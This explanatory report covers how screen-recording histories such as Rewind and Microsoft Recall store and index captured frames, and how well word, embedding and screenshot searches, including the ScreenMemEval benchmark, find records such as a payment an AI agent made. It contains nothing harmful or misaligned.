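Glama's *Rewind.ai Database Schema* reconstructs the structure of Rewind's encrypted database from the code of RewindDB, a separate program. The database had about 55 tables, but a text search needs only six.

| Table | What one row holds |
|---|---|
| searchRanking | The text of one frame, ready for searching |
| doc_segment | The link from that text to its frame and segment |
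| frame | The capture time and the frame's position in a video file |
| video | The location of the video file |
| segment | A stretch of time in one window, with the application, window title and web address |
| node | One piece of text in a frame, with its place in the frame's text and its rectangle on the screen |

With invented row numbers, a search for "oduyaprint" could run like this:

1. The software looks up the word in searchRanking and gets row 8214.
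2. In doc_segment, row 8214 belongs to frame 8190 and segment 331.
3. Frame 8190 has the time 14:32:06 and is image 47 in a video file. The software opens the file and extracts the image.
4. Segment 331 supplies the application (a web browser), the window title ("New payment") and the bank's web address.
5. The match starts at character 412 of the frame's text. One row of the node table covers characters 403 to 429, which hold the whole address accounts@oduyaprint.example, and gives its rectangle. The software draws the highlight there.

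Each row of searchRanking covers a whole frame, so a search for the recipient and the amount matches any frame that displays both, even if the name is in an email and the amount is in an unrelated form. The node table stores a window number for each piece of text, so a tool could check that the name and the amount were in the same window.

Some details of the reconstruction look doubtful. Glama describes the second searchable column as timestamp information, for example, although the schema names it "otherText".

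### What CyberCX found in the Recall preview

Stanford, Khatri and Moore (2024) described a similar arrangement in *Forensic Applications of Microsoft Recall*. The main database had a row for each event in which a window opened, changed or was captured in a frame. A second table held the OCR text, and a third listed the applications. The frames were JPEG files in a folder, and the row for each capture event included the file's name.

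A match in the OCR text therefore led to a capture event, which gave the time, the window title and the image, and from there to the application. Stanford's *Windows.System.Recall.WindowCaptureEvent*, written for the forensic tool Velociraptor, makes all these links in one database query. The CyberCX account describes no table of text positions like Rewind's, so an investigator working from the raw files would have to find the value in the image by eye.

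Recall kept two stores of embeddings beside its main database, one for text and one for images. Willison explains in *My Twitter thread figuring out the AI features in Microsoft's Recall* that a model turned each screenshot into an embedding. The software could compare this with the embedding of a typed description, so "blue dress" would find pictures of blue dresses. According to Willison, a Microsoft engineer confirmed that the search ran on the user's own computer and did not use Microsoft's Phi-3 language models.

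Stanford and colleagues tested the preview on a rented virtual machine, using an unofficial tool to switch Recall on without the special hardware. They typed some commands into a terminal window and then queried the database, which returned the commands and their output because the OCR had covered the entire window. Investigators normally get terminal output only if an administrator set up logging beforehand or the intruder saved it. Recall would also capture the output of an agent that works by typing commands, as long as the output was still on the screen when Recall saved a frame.

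The software saved OCR text only when it captured a frame, not each time a window changed, so its record of window titles was more complete than the searchable text. Search by meaning also failed in one test. After Stanford and colleagues looked at pictures of puppies, they searched for "dogs" and Recall returned none of the pictures. They suspected their unofficial installation was the cause, so the failure is weak evidence of how well the finished product searches images.

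All of this describes the June 2024 preview. Its database was unencrypted, and Microsoft has since rebuilt the feature's security, so the file locations, table names and Stanford's query may no longer apply. The general design may well be the same, since Recall still offers both text and visual matches.

### Ranking by words

FTS5 is SQLite's full-text search module, and the names of Rewind's supporting tables suggest that searchRanking used it. Like the index at the back of a book, an FTS5 index lists the rows that contain each word, along with the word's position in each row. In an example from SQLite's documentation, the index for 1,636 MiB of emails took 743 MiB with positions and 134 MiB with only row numbers. The smaller index doesn't support phrase searches, which are essential for finding amounts.

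To put the matches in order, FTS5 uses BM25, a formula that gives rare words more weight:

score = sum over the search terms of IDF × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *bL*))

Here *f* is the number of times the term appears in the frame's text, and *L* is the length of that text divided by the average length. FTS5 fixes *k* at 1.2 and *b* at 0.75. IDF measures how rare the term is and equals ln((*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5)), where *N* is the number of frames and *n* is the number that contain the term.

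Suppose an agent's session has 5,000 frames, of which 40 contain the supplier's name, "Oduya", and 1,500 contain "payment". The IDF of "Oduya" is about 4.8 and that of "payment" is about 0.85, so "Oduya" counts nearly six times as much.

The formula also favours short texts. One mention in a frame with half the average amount of text multiplies the IDF by 1.26, while two mentions in a frame with twice the average multiply it by only 1.07. A payment form that fills the screen could outrank a long email thread that names the supplier twice, which happens to suit the reviewer. But if the form stayed open for six frames, all six have nearly the same text and score, so sorting them by time is more useful.

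### Ranking by meaning, and the trouble with numbers

Embedding search can find a page headed "Remittance" when the user types "payment", but BM25 cannot because the query and the page share no words.

Embeddings can also miss passages that contain the query's exact words. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) reports such misses in tests on a collection of short captions, where embeddings did worse than BM25 when the query named a specific thing and better when it was abstract.

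Embedding models are particularly weak at handling numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 of them on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question came with two answers that were identical except for the number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. A model was correct if it placed the question closer to the right answer. Guessing would give 50%, and the models averaged 54%. On four-digit whole numbers they averaged exactly 50%. Writing the number with a comma, as in 3,035, hardly helped. Even Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the stronger models, reached only 53.3%.

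These questions require comparing two quantities, which is harder than recognising the same number twice, so they are only indirect evidence about a search for 1,250.00. *NumColBERT* (2026) is indirect evidence for the same reason. It describes embedding search as weak on queries with numerical conditions and surveys fixes such as separate modules that extract quantities and units.

Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) ran an experiment closer to the reviewer's task in *Beyond Top-K*. They asked an AI model 51 questions about a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat, varying the method that fetched passages for it. In 24 of the questions, the answer was a single printed figure. The model got 15 of these right with BM25, 3 with embeddings and 5 with the two combined.

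The report contained 58,791 numbers but only 15,960 different ones, and many appeared in similar rows. A screen history that shows the same list of transactions in frame after frame would be similarly repetitive. The size of the gap between BM25 and embeddings is less certain. Across all 51 questions, BM25 scored 51.0% and embeddings 15.7%, but Tamang and colleagues raised the embedding score to 35.3% by adjusting the settings. They also wrote the questions themselves and acknowledged that some they added later were in areas where they knew embedding search was weak.

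### Merging the two rankings

Many search tools run both methods and merge the results. BM25 scores and embedding similarities are on different scales, so adding them up makes little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion, which Gordon Cormack and colleagues proposed in 2009, ignores the scores and uses only the positions:

merged score = sum over the rankings of 1/(*k* + rank)

The constant *k* is usually 60 and is unrelated to the *k* in BM25. A frame missing from a ranking gets no score from it.

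If the reviewer types "Oduya Print 1,250.00" and the word search accepts frames that contain any of the terms, it ranks the payment form first because the form contains all of them. But most of the form's text is the bank's menus and labels, so its embedding resembles those of other pages on the bank's site, and the embedding search doesn't return it.

| Frame | Rank by words | Rank by embeddings | Merged score |
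|---|---|---|---|
| Email with the invoice | 2 | 1 | 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.0325 |
| Oduya Print's price list | 4 | 2 | 1/64 + 1/62 = 0.0318 |
| Confirmation page | 3 | 4 | 1/63 + 1/64 = 0.0315 |
| Payment form | 1 | None | 1/61 = 0.0164 |

The form drops from first place to last, behind a price list that may not mention the amount. Any frame in the top 61 of both rankings would place above it. Agreement between the two methods is a good sign when someone half remembers a recipe, but favoring it in a search for an exact value can push the best result far down the list.

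Merging may partly explain why the combined method did so badly in Tamang and colleagues' test, but their version also used a second model to reorder the merged results, which could be the cause instead. Recall avoids the merging problem by showing text matches and visual matches under separate headings. A tool for reviewers should also list exact matches separately.

### How an index splits 1,250.00

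Before FTS5 can list words, a component called a tokeniser splits the text into pieces called tokens. The default tokeniser keeps runs of letters and digits together and treats everything else as a separator, including commas, full stops, currency signs and the @ in an email address. It turns "1,250.00" into three tokens: 1, 250 and 00.

The query goes through the same process. If the search tool puts quotation marks around what the user types, FTS5 looks for the tokens side by side in the same order. The table shows what a quoted search for "1,250.00" finds under the default settings.

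| Text in the index | Tokens | Found? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250.00 | 1 / 250 / 00 | Yes |
| 1.250,00 (a common European format) | 1 / 250 / 00 | Yes |
| −1,250.00 (a refund) | 1 / 250 / 00 | Yes |
| 1250.00 | 1250 / 00 | No |
| USD1,250.00 | usd1 / 250 / 00 | No |
| 1,25O.00 (OCR read a zero as a letter O) | 1 / 25o / 00 | No |

The failure to match "1250.00" matters most in practice. Many payment forms accept an amount without the comma, so an agent may well type "1250.00" after reading "1,250.00" on the invoice. A search for "1,250.00" would then find the invoice but miss the payment.

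The address accounts@oduyaprint.example becomes the tokens "accounts", "oduyaprint" and "example". Searching for the full address or for "oduyaprint" works. Searching for "oduya" fails because it is only part of a token, and "Oduya Print" fails because it is two tokens and the address has "oduyaprint" as one. A reviewer who searches for the supplier by name will miss a form that shows only the address.

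FTS5 also removes accents from Latin letters by default. If a fraudster registered accounts@oduyaprínt.example, with an accent on the i, a search for the genuine address would return the false one as an exact match. The programmer can turn this off with a setting.

Programmers can choose other rules, and Rewind and Recall may have done so. A reviewer can find out which rules an unfamiliar tool uses by searching for an amount visible in some frame, with and without its comma.

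### Allowing for different formats

The simplest remedy is to search for the amount as a phrase, with the search tool passing FTS5 the whole string in quotation marks, as in "1,250.00". If the tool instead splits the amount into 1, 250 and 00, FTS5 matches any frame that contains all three terms, such as one showing an email sent at 1:00 and the words "250 results". The false matches that remain with a phrase search are mostly other uses of the same digits, such as a refund of the same size or 1,250.00 in another currency. Shortening the phrase to "1,250" adds more false matches, such as 1,250.75 and 1,250,000.

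A reviewer can also search for several forms of the number at once. Because the search treats all separators alike, the phrases "1,250.00" and "1250.00" together cover the British, German, French and Swiss ways of writing the amount. Adding "1250" and "1,250" catches pages that leave out the decimals, but also brings in invoice numbers, quantities and image sizes. Amounts joined to a currency code, such as USD1,250.00, need their own phrase.

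A more thorough solution is to store a second, normalised copy of the text in which every amount has the same format. Tamang and colleagues did this for their financial report, which had 14,269 numbers with grouping commas. A search for 48964.89 found nothing in the original text, which had 48,964.89, but found the amount in the normalised copy. Results still pointed to the original lines, so a reader could check them.

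The benefit did not show up in the final scores. The AI model answered 34 of the 51 questions correctly when it searched the original text and 30 when it searched the normalised copy, a difference small enough to be chance. Perhaps the model tried another spelling when a search failed. A human reviewer could do the same, but only if they knew that a comma might have caused the empty result.

Normalising can create false matches too. "1.250" means one thousand two hundred and fifty in Germany and one and a quarter in Britain, so the software has to pick one meaning or store both. If it strips the decimal point along with the commas, 1,250.00 becomes 125000 and matches 125,000. Normalising also cannot correct errors already in the text. The program that converted Tamang and colleagues' report from PDF separated some decimal points from their digits, so interest rates of 11.00 and 10.00 appeared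 as 1100 and 1000.

A separate table can store identifiers such as account numbers and addresses as they were displayed, without tokenising them. pkg.go.dev's *store* (2026) documents a small open-source package that does this for AI agents' notes, looking up names and reference numbers outside the full-text index so that splitting the text cannot lose them. In a screen history, such a table would produce very few false matches, but it would miss any identifier in a format the programmer had not anticipated.

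FTS5 can also index every sequence of three characters instead of whole words. This trigram index finds any string of three or more characters, wherever it occurs. A search for "oduya" finds the email address, and "1,250.00" finds USD1,250.00. But the comma now counts as a character, so "1250.00" still misses "1,250.00" unless the software has normalised both.

The drawback is a new kind of false match, in which the search string is part of a longer one. A search for "1,250.00" also matches 11,250.00 and 31,250.00. Short strings of digits are more likely to match this way. If a page lists a hundred random ten-digit reference numbers, there is about a 7% chance that 1250 appears inside one of them. The index is also larger, since it has an entry for nearly every character.

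### Searching text that OCR has misread

Most of these remedies assume that the characters are right. In the 1990s, researchers began using scanned paper to measure what happens when they are wrong. *The TREC-5 Confusion Track* (Kantor and Voorhees, 2000) describes a 1996 test at TREC, the regular evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The collection had 55,600 documents whose true text was known. OCR on images of the pages got about 5% of characters wrong, and OCR on lower-resolution copies of the images got about 20% wrong. Research teams then searched each version of the text for the same 49 documents.

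The table gives each team's best result at each error level. The first number is how many of the 49 targets reached the top ten. The second is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1/rank over all searches and counts a missing document as zero.

| Team | True text | 5% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Federal Institute of Technology (ETH) | 45 (0.74) | 37 (0.57) | 33 (0.50) |
| CLARITECH | 44 (0.73) | 30 (0.40) | 21 (0.21) |
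| George Mason University | 29 (0.39) | 25 (0.31) | 20 (0.22) |

ETH and CLARITECH had similar results at first, but their results then diverged. Both were designed to recover the original text, but CLARITECH replaced each unrecognised word with its single best guess, while ETH allowed for several possible readings of the same stretch of characters. The systems differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that searches work better when they keep the alternatives than when they commit to one correction.

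George Mason's team broke the text into overlapping groups of four characters, so that one wrong letter spoiled only some of them. As errors increased, the system's performance fell proportionally less than CLARITECH's, but it started much lower. Short strings have fewer groups, so one error spoils a larger share of them. With groups of three, an error in the middle of "oduyaprint" leaves five of eight groups intact, while one in the middle of "1,250.00" leaves three of six.

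Twenty years later, Soo and Frieder (2016), in *Revisiting Known-Item Retrieval in Degraded Document Collections*, repeated the searches with Solr, a widely used open-source search engine. With default settings it scored 0.56 at 5% errors, about as good as ETH's best, and 0.30 at 20%, far worse than ETH's. They then replaced each unrecognised word with a few candidate corrections, chosen partly by its spelling and partly by the words around it. This raised the scores to 0.66 and 0.49. Longer lists made the results worse because the added words changed what the documents appeared to be about.

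The reviewer's task is probably harder than these scores suggest. A typical TREC-5 query, for "theft data on the Chevrolet Corsica", gives the search engine several words to match, and a long document may repeat them. A reviewer who searches for one amount has a single short string, and at a 5% error rate OCR reads that string correctly only about two times in three. Soo and Frieder did not try to correct misread numbers.

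### Near matches for amounts

The usual way to find a misread string is to accept anything within a small edit distance, the count of insertions, deletions and substitutions also used to calculate the character error rate. In a follow-up experiment in NIST's *Proceedings* (1996), CLARITECH expanded the queries with similar words from the damaged text. With ordinary words, a dictionary helps to rule out bad candidates, but Soo and Frieder found that many more than five dictionary words were often a single edit away from a misread one, and edit distance gave no basis for choosing among them.

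There is no dictionary of amounts, because any combination of digits is a possible amount. 54 other amounts differ from 1,250.00 by one digit. But if the software allows one wrong digit in each token (1, 250 and 00), as a simple add-on to a word index might, it accepts 10 × 28 × 19 combinations, or 5,320 amounts.

A narrower rule accepts only confusions between a digit and a letter that resembles it, such as 0 and O. Five of the digits in "1,250.00" resemble letters, so there are 32 spellings to search for. Every misspelling contains a letter, so none is a different amount, and the search gains almost no false matches. A TREC-5 team from the Australian National University did something similar with words. It compared a sample of damaged text with the original to learn which errors were common, then added the likely misreadings to each query.

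This rule cannot help when OCR mistakes one digit for another, such as a 3 for an 8. The reviewer then has to use the wider search and check the frames, or search for other text that was on screen at the same time.

### Narrowing by application and time

Filters make the wider searches practical. Rewind's segments include the application, window title and web address, and the Recall preview linked each capture to an application and a time. Suppose a loose search for the amount returns 200 frames from an eight-hour session, nearly all false matches spread evenly over the session. Limiting the search to the ten minutes when the agent was using the bank's website would leave about four.

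A filter adds no false matches, but a wrong one excludes the right frame. Filtering by application is often too coarse, because the supplier's site and the bank's site both run in the browser. Filtering by web address is better where the tool stores it, but if an agent paid through a command-line program, a filter on the bank's address would miss the payment.

Filtering by time can also miss the right frames. The CyberCX query converts Recall's timestamps to Coordinated Universal Time, which is five hours ahead of New York in December. A reviewer in New York who filtered the results for 14:00 to 15:00 would miss a payment made at 14:32 local time, because the query lists it as 19:32. Rewind's database used two time formats, according to Glama, and a search that handled only one would silently skip the frames stored in the other.

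## How often search finds the right recording

A search can fail because the software saved no frame, OCR misread a digit or the index split an amount at the comma. Measuring how often searches succeed takes a long screen history, questions about it and a list of the frames that answer each question. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no public collection with all three, so they built ScreenMemEval and released it in November. In *StreamEmbed*, they used it to compare text indexes with screenshot indexes and to test their method of the same name, which builds a screenshot index faster.

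### Three histories and 10,426 questions

Two of the histories, which Ko and colleagues took from a public dataset, show people doing assigned tasks on websites and in desktop programs on Windows. The third shows a computer-use agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, working through the 184 tasks of a test called myPCBench. Those tasks center on one invented person, whose files are on a Linux virtual machine along with 17 web applications.

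Each history is made up of recordings, with one frame every five seconds. A recording is an unbroken run of frames that covers one task. The agent's tasks took many steps, so a language model split them into 787 sub-tasks, each counted as one recording. Ko and colleagues then placed the sub-tasks on a simulated 43-day calendar.

| | First worker | Second worker | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 117 | 57 | 43 (simulated) |
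| Screen time | 88 hours | 18 hours | 78 hours |
| Frames | 63,500 | 12,800 | 55,900 |
| Recordings | 2,105 | 946 | 787 |
| Average recording | 30 frames (2.5 minutes) | 13 frames (about 1 minute) | 71 frames (6 minutes) |
| Questions | 5,111 | 3,507 | 1,808 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the questions from notes that gave each recording's task, application and time. The questions covered what the person had done, where, when or how they had done it, or which value they had entered. One question was which return date the person set for a round trip involving JFK airport (June 20th). The model was not given the frames or the OCR text, so its wording could not favour one kind of index.

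The same model then compared each question with similar recordings. If another recording contained a different answer, the model discarded the question. If another contained the same answer, the model marked that recording as relevant too. For the agent's history, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also checked that the screens and the agent's actions supported the answer.

About one question in seven takes several recordings to answer. These questions ask how often something happened, which of two values was larger, which of two events came first, or which took longer. Ko and colleagues kept a comparison, order or duration question only if a language model answered it correctly from all the relevant recordings and failed when any one of them was missing.

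### What counts as a hit

The score is Recall@10, a standard measure unrelated to Microsoft's Recall. A search returns ten frames, and the score is the fraction of the pieces of evidence needed to answer the question that those frames cover. A piece is covered if at least one frame comes from a recording that supplies it. A question about a single recording scores 0 or 1. If someone asks how many times they searched Airbnb in September, and the ten frames come from two of the three occasions, the score is 2/3. Ko and colleagues averaged the scores over all the questions in each history.

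Picking frames at random would rarely find the right recording. Ten random frames would include one from a particular 71-frame recording of the agent about 1.3% of the time, and one from a typical recording of the first worker about 0.5% of the time.

### Pixels beat text on all three histories

The text indexes used output from Apple Vision, the OCR software built into macOS. Ko and colleagues ranked this text with BM25, with embeddings, or with both merged. For the screenshot indexes, they embedded the frames directly. They also fine-tuned (further trained) some of the models on 1,000 questions about the earliest part of the first worker's history. They used the other two histories to test whether that training also helps with a new person and with an agent.

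| Index | First worker | Second worker | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, ranked by BM25 | 58.6 | 56.7 | 35.3 |
| Text, fine-tuned embeddings | 77.4 | 77.4 | 51.3 |
| Text, fine-tuned embeddings merged with BM25 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 53.2 |
| Screenshots, embeddings without fine-tuning | 81.4 | 82.3 | 58.6 |
| Screenshots, fine-tuned embeddings | 83.4 | 84.5 | 58.2 |
| Screenshots, StreamEmbed | 82.1 | 83.3 | 57.6 |

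The last five rows all use Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, which can embed either text or images. With the same fine-tuning, it scored 5 to 6 points higher on frames than the best text index did. Using larger models on the text didn't close this gap. One of the biggest, Qwen3-Emb-8B, scored 75.0, 72.8 and 46.0 without fine-tuning.

BM25 did far worse than either kind of embedding, probably in part because of how the questions are worded. "Which work app did I update my profile photo in?" contains few words that would have been on screen. Merging BM25 with the embeddings still helped a little, by 1.2 to 1.9 points. The word matches added some useful evidence for these questions, which describe what someone did, but merging can push the right frame down the list in a search for an exact amount.

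Ko and colleagues also replaced Apple Vision with RapidOCR, a free program. Scores rose or fell by at most 1.6 points, so misread characters probably do not explain why text scored lower. However, the comparison covers only embeddings, and BM25 could be more sensitive to the choice of program.

### Why OCR text loses information

Ko and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. OCR puts the words that answer a question into one long text with everything else on the screen, including menus and other open windows. Without the layout, a model has little evidence of which words belong together. OCR also misses information that isn't text, such as which option someone has selected.

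Ko and colleagues illustrate this with four questions. In each case both the ordinary screenshot index and StreamEmbed ranked a correct frame first, while the text index ranked the right recording between 16th and 752nd. For a question about which television the worker had added to a newly created wishlist, the text index's top result was a frame of an LG television being added to a Costco shopping cart. For a question about the profile photo, it returned someone setting a desktop background. They chose these examples from questions on which the methods disagreed, so the examples show how text search can fail but not how often.

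In the Costco case, the two pages may have had nearly the same text, with a television, a price and a button for adding it to something. A similar problem would arise on the payment form if the reviewer asked which account the agent had selected, because OCR would list every saved payee in the menu without showing which one was highlighted.

In this comparison, Ko and colleagues tested only OCR text and embedded each frame's text as a single unit. Tools like screenpipe take accessibility text from the window in focus, which leaves out much of the clutter from other windows. Using that text might close part of the gap in results, though nobody has measured this on these histories.

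### The cost of indexing pixels

Building a screenshot index is much slower than building a text index. On an Apple M2 Pro laptop chip, OCR took 0.34 seconds per frame and embedding the text took another 0.31, or 0.65 seconds in total. Embedding the frame itself took 2.33 seconds. At one frame every five seconds, that would occupy the graphics processor for 28 minutes of every hour of use. At one frame every two seconds, it could not keep up. The main processor took 5.4 to 5.8 seconds per frame, which is too slow even for the five-second interval.

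Most of that work is repetitive. Ko and colleagues divided frames into blocks of 32×32 pixels and counted those that matched a neighbouring block or had not changed in the past five seconds. These blocks made up 72.4% of the first worker's history, 63.3% of the second's and 75.6% of the agent's. In natural video they made up 6% to 19%, because real surfaces have texture and a moving camera changes nearly every pixel.

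StreamEmbed skips the repeated work as follows:

1. It compares each block with the blocks to its left and above, and drops the block if no pixel differs from one of them by more than 8 of the 255 brightness levels. It keeps a few blocks from each large blank area, so that the model still registers the area's size.
2. It compares each remaining block with the version it last processed. If the block has changed by more than the same 8 levels, the model processes it again. Otherwise the model reuses its stored intermediate results.
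3. Every ten frames, or when more than 90% of the remaining blocks have changed, it processes all of them afresh so that small errors do not build up.
4. A small adjustment to the model, which Ko and colleagues trained separately, brings the resulting embedding closer to the one that the full frame would have produced.

A changed digit in an amount would normally alter some pixels by far more than 8 levels, so the model would process that block again.

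StreamEmbed took 0.63 to 0.84 seconds per frame, about the same as the best text index, and scored 0.6 to 1.3 points below the fine-tuned screenshot index. Ko and colleagues describe it as up to 3.7 times faster than that index. Part of that speedup comes from replacing one step of the model with an equivalent but faster calculation, which doesn't depend on repetition. This change alone cut the time from 2.33 to 1.65 seconds, and it would also work in the ordinary screenshot index. Compared with that faster index, StreamEmbed is 2.0 to 2.6 times faster.

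At one frame every five seconds, it would still use the graphics processor 13% to 17% of the time, which a laptop user might notice on battery power.

### Memory for years of frames

A search over embeddings compares the question with every stored frame, so it runs fastest if the index fits in the computer's working memory. Recording one frame every five seconds for eight hours a day produces 2.1 million frames in a year. At 4,096 bytes per full embedding, the index takes up 8.6 GB.

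Ko and colleagues cut this to 0.13 GB by keeping only the first 512 of the embedding's 2,048 numbers in memory, at one bit each. The software uses these 64-byte codes to pick the 1,000 most promising frames, then ranks those with the full embeddings, which it reads from disk. Five simulated years fit in 0.67 GB, and a search took about a tenth of a second. Recall@10 was the same as with the full embeddings in memory.

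That last result comes from the real histories, the longest of which has 63,500 frames. The simulated years consist of copies of real embeddings with random noise added, and Ko and colleagues used them only to measure memory and speed. A shortlist of 1,000 is 1.6% of the first worker's frames but only 0.01% of five years' worth, and Ko and colleagues did not test whether the right frame would still make the shortlist in the larger history. A larger history also has more wrong frames that resemble the right one, which would probably lower any index's score.

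The images still take up most of the storage. Screenpipe's makers estimate 80 KB per frame, so a year of frames would take about 168 GB, compared with 8.6 GB for the full embeddings.

### Why every method does worse on the agent's history

All the scores are more than 20 points lower for the agent than for the human workers. Ko and colleagues do not explain why, but their figures rule out some possibilities.

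From the first worker to the agent, the best text index fell by 25.4 points and the fine-tuned screenshot index, which uses no OCR, fell by 25.2, so poor OCR on Linux screens is unlikely to be the cause. The fine-tuning is not responsible either, because the original model fell almost as far, from 81.4 to 58.6. The amount of material also doesn't explain the drop, since the agent's history has the fewest recordings.

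The remaining explanations are conjecture. One is that the agent's recordings resemble each other. Splitting 184 tasks into 787 sub-tasks gives about four recordings per task, and neighbouring sub-tasks may show the same windows with small differences. A search could find the right task but the wrong sub-task, which would count as a failure. A larger version of the model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gained 3.3 points on the agent's history but only 0.8 on each of the workers', as one might expect if the agent's screens require finer distinctions. Anyone with the data could test this by counting a result as correct if it came from any part of the right task.

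Long recordings may also crowd the results. The search ranks individual frames, so ten nearly identical frames of one wrong page can fill the whole list. Scores on questions that need several recordings are consistent with this: the fine-tuned screenshot index scored 63.7 for the second worker, whose recordings are shortest, 54.2 for the first worker, and 40.9 for the agent, whose recordings are longest. Crowding explains less of the drop on single-recording questions, where the index scored about the same for the two workers (89.2 and 87.3) although the first worker's recordings are more than twice as long. If crowding is a large part of the problem, a search tool could reduce it by showing only one frame from each recording.

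The simulated calendar is another possible cause. Some questions ask when something happened or what the person did on a certain afternoon, and every method would have failed on these if the clock on the agent's screen had not followed the invented dates. Ko and colleagues say that most frames in all three histories show a clock and that a search can match times on the screen, which suggests that the clock did follow those dates.

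### A right recording is not yet the right frame

The fine-tuned screenshot index scored 59.9 on questions about a single recording of the agent. At that rate, a reviewer who asked how much the agent paid Oduya Print would get at least one frame from the right recording in about six searches out of ten. The results might not include the payment form, because a frame of the agent opening the bank's home page five minutes before it entered the amount would count as a hit.

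For a reviewer, it is more useful to measure whether the results include a frame that shows the answer. To prepare for this on the agent's history, Ko and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra mark the frames that show the evidence for each question. Each marked frame counts together with the near-identical frames around it. They do not report the resulting scores, which could be much lower than those in the table but not higher, because every marked frame lies inside a relevant recording.

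They also don't report separate results for "which value" questions, the type closest to the reviewer's interest. They have released the histories, questions and labels, so other researchers could work out both.

The benchmark's "which value" questions describe an action and ask for the value, so they don't test a search for an amount such as "1,250.00". Reviewers often have the value and want to find the action. BM25's 35.3 on the agent's history and a screenshot index's 58.2 are therefore weak evidence of how well either method finds an amount that the reviewer types exactly. Embedding models in general are poor at telling one number from another, as Deng and colleagues found with text.

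The questions are also less ambiguous than a reviewer's would be. If Opus 5.5 wrote all five types for each of the agent's 787 recordings, it produced 3,935 questions, and fewer than half passed the checks. The judge removed questions that had different answers in two recordings. If the agent had paid Oduya Print three different amounts in one month, for example, the judge would have removed a question about "the payment".

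### A smaller test that scores the answers

An earlier benchmark, ScreenshotVQA, measures whether a system answers questions correctly, not whether it finds the right frames. In *MIRIX*, Wang and Chen (2025) collected screenshots from three PhD students, capturing one per second and removing near-duplicates. The heaviest user produced 5,886 images in one day, while the lightest produced 5,349 in over a month. The students wrote 87 questions about their own histories, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

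MIRIX itself is a memory system for AI assistants. Models go through the screenshots and write what seems important into a small database, which has separate sections for events, facts, procedures, documents and so on. One section, the "knowledge vault", keeps details such as addresses and phone numbers word for word. MIRIX then answers questions from the database without storing the images. Wang and Chen compared it with two other methods:

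- Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, which received the latest 3,600 screenshots, shrunk to 256×256 pixels so that they would fit.
- SigLIP, a model that embeds images, which selected the 50 screenshots closest to the question and passed them to Gemini to answer.

| Method | Student 1 (11 questions) | Student 2 (21 questions) | Student 3 (55 questions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 0% | 9.5% | 25.5% | 11.7% |
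| SigLIP and Gemini | 36.4% | 41.4% | 54.5% | 44.1% |
| MIRIX | 54.5% | 56.7% | 67.3% | 59.5% |

Wang and Chen report 35% higher accuracy, which is a relative figure. The lead over SigLIP is 15 percentage points, and for the first student it amounts to two questions. The second student's scores include 41.4% and 56.7%, which no whole number of correct answers out of the stated 21 can give. Those scores match 12 out of 29 and 17 out of 30, so Wang and Chen may have changed the set of questions between runs. They have not released the data, so nobody else can check.

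Gemini's poor result is easier to understand, because most text on a computer screen is illegible at 256×256 pixels and 3,600 images cover less than a day of the first student's history.

MIRIX's database averaged 16 MB, against 15 GB for the SigLIP method's images, but an answer drawn from the database comes with no frame for a reviewer to check it against. Memory systems have since moved towards keeping more. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *MIRIX-2.0* that condensing memories can permanently lose details, and their system keeps complete records. The benchmarks listed in their abstract cover conversations, documents and agent tasks, but not screen histories.

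### Finding a page by eye

Before language models could answer such questions, people searched screen histories by looking through them. Hu and Lee (2020) tested how well this worked with ScreenTrack, a Mac program that took screenshots at regular intervals and turned each day's images into a time-lapse video. Users dragged a slider until they recognised the page they wanted, then clicked a button to reopen it. The program had no text search.

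Twenty university students browsed online shops for furniture, once with ScreenTrack running and once without. They then had to reopen the pages of their favourite products. With ScreenTrack this took 27.1 seconds on average, compared with 42.9 seconds using the browser's history, a web search or any other ordinary method. The students got faster with practice, apparently because more of them learned to drag the slider instead of replaying the video from the start.

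In a second study, eight people began two slide presentations and came back at least 48 hours later to finish them. Those using ScreenTrack generally resumed work sooner, with one exception. One participant had stopped while typing a search for family-friendly restaurants in Honolulu, and the video showed the half-finished search, which the slides did not.

Hu and Lee acknowledged that the method depends on a rough idea of when something happened and works best when pages look different from one another. Their volunteers searched a short history soon after making it, and furniture is easy to recognise. Someone reviewing an agent's work has no memory of the pages, and payment forms look much alike. Still, the figures show that a person with the right ten minutes of frames can often find a page in half a minute without an index.

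### How well Recall's own search works

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of Recall's search accuracy. Ko and colleagues built their own text and screenshot indexes and did not test Microsoft's. Microsoft told testers in *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024) that AI can make mistakes and asked them to report results that looked wrong, but gave no error rate.

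The closest thing to a measurement is a quick trial by CNBC reporter Jordan Novet in November 2024, described in NBC Connecticut's *Microsoft is finally testing its Recall photographic memory search feature*. Novet could see the word "Yankees" in two saved frames, but a search returned only one as a text match. Novet's surname appeared in eight frames, and Recall returned two. That is three out of ten, and ten frames and two words are far too few for a reliable rate. However, these were exact words in frames that Recall had already saved, which is the easiest case for a text index. The OCR may have missed the words, or Recall may have hidden results that looked alike.

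Novet also found that Recall did poorly at describing pictures. A saved street scene contained a stoplight, a smokestack and street signs. Searches for each found nothing, but typing "one way" brought up the frame.

Shubham Agarwal used the preview for a month and had better results with text. In Laptop Mag's *Life with Microsoft Recall*, Agarwal describes forgetting to bookmark a Black Friday deal on smart glasses, then finding the page within seconds by typing the remembered price into Recall. Only this trial resembles a reviewer's search for an amount, and it is a single success. Visual match results were usually empty or wrong. A search for "spreadsheet" returned documents containing the word but not the spreadsheets Agarwal had worked on for hours.

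Other testers had better results with images. heise online's *First experiences with Recall* describes a trial of the first build in 2024, on a cloud machine without the special AI chip. Searches were slow, but Recall found a bicycle that had appeared only in a picture. Android Authority's reviewer searched for Shiba Inu dogs and got a frame with a dog so small that the reviewer missed it at first. Windows Central's *The verdict is in*, written after about a week with the preview, was also favourable.

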